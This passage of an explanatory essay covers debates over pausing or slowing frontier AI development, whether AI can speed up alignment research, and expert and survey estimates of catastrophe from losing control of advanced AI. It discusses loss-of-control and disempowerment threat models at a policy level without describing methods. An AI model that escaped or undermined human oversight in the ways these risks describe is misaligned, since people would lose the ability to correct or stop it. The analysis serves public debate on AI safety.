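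Larsen and colleagues still support the proposal if a reasonable third party enforces it, because people could improve a flawed standard once it existed. They worry more generally that companies could keep discovering better training methods while a limit is in force, then apply them all at once when it ends. Slowing down could then produce the kind of large jump in capability that an overseer handles worst. They would also limit research into better pretraining methods, and they note that lifting a limit gradually would reduce the jump.

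### The argument over a pause

The AI Futures Project wants to go much further than these measures. It recommends pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, to buy time and show China that the United States is serious, and then trying very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China seemed determined to race regardless, American developers would resume, but as slowly as they could without losing their lead. Lifland writes that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so he thinks a slowdown in the United States alone will probably not be enough.

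Amodei thinks a pause is neither feasible nor desirable. He argues that authoritarian states must not be the first to build powerful AI, that AI will bring great benefits in medicine and other fields, and that people can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. He believes that the right choices can make the risks "very small".

Much of this disagreement is about bootstrapping. Lifland doubts that people are within a year or two of knowing how to align a superintelligence with high confidence, even if AI speeds up the research. The parts of the research that AI cannot speed up limit how much it can help. Suppose the problem would take human researchers ten years. If AI can do nine-tenths of the work 30 times as fast, the whole job takes about 16 months. If it can do only half of the work that fast, the job takes more than five years. Amodei writes that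 American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. That lead would be too short in either case, but a fairly modest slowdown could make up the difference in the first.

In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects that Amodei asserts in the same essay, without arguing for it, that careful work can make AI safe. Mowshowitz grants that careless developers would make the risks much worse, and that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems. That record is weaker evidence about systems that people can no longer check. He also objects to Anthropic's hope that others will follow its example of responsible development. To set that example most effectively, Anthropic has to stay in the lead, which encourages its rivals to race as well.

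Häggström thinks that a company on course to destroy the world should stop, regardless of what its competitors do. Critics usually reply that the competitors would overtake it within months and that a less careful company might then be in the lead. How much a lone pause would achieve depends on whether it persuaded governments and other companies to act, as its supporters hope. A company that paused capabilities research could still use its existing models for alignment research.

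### Expert estimates of catastrophe

Experts' probabilities of catastrophe are hard to compare because they depend on different assumptions. Redwood Research tentatively gives AI systems a better than 90% chance of managing the risks successfully, assuming that people have made a good start on deferring to them and that the systems have a small or moderate lead, such as a month, over other dangers. Amodei's "very small" risk assumes that developers and governments make the right choices. Häggström considers a catastrophe likely if Anthropic carries out its current plan.

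These views could all be right. If we take Redwood Research's figure as 90% and assume that every bad start ends in catastrophe, the overall risk is about 15% when the chance of a good start is 95%, and 64% when that chance is 40%. Nearly all the disagreement could therefore be about how likely people are to make a good start, which Redwood Research's figure does not measure.

Surveys provide less conditional estimates. In 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. When they asked how likely future advances in AI were to cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, the median answer was 5%. When they asked how likely this outcome was to result from people being unable to control advanced AI, the median was 10%. The second question covers only one way the first outcome could happen, so its median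 should have been lower, not twice as high, even though different researchers answered the two questions.

Forecasters usually improve by finding out how their earlier predictions turned out. Humanity has never lost control to AI or safely handed alignment research over to it, so nobody has a record of predicting either. Agreement among experts would be weak evidence, because most of them have read the same arguments and would make the same mistakes. The people giving the estimates are also not a neutral sample. Leaders of AI companies have strong incentives to think their plans are safe, and people who choose to work on AI risk were probably already more worried than average.
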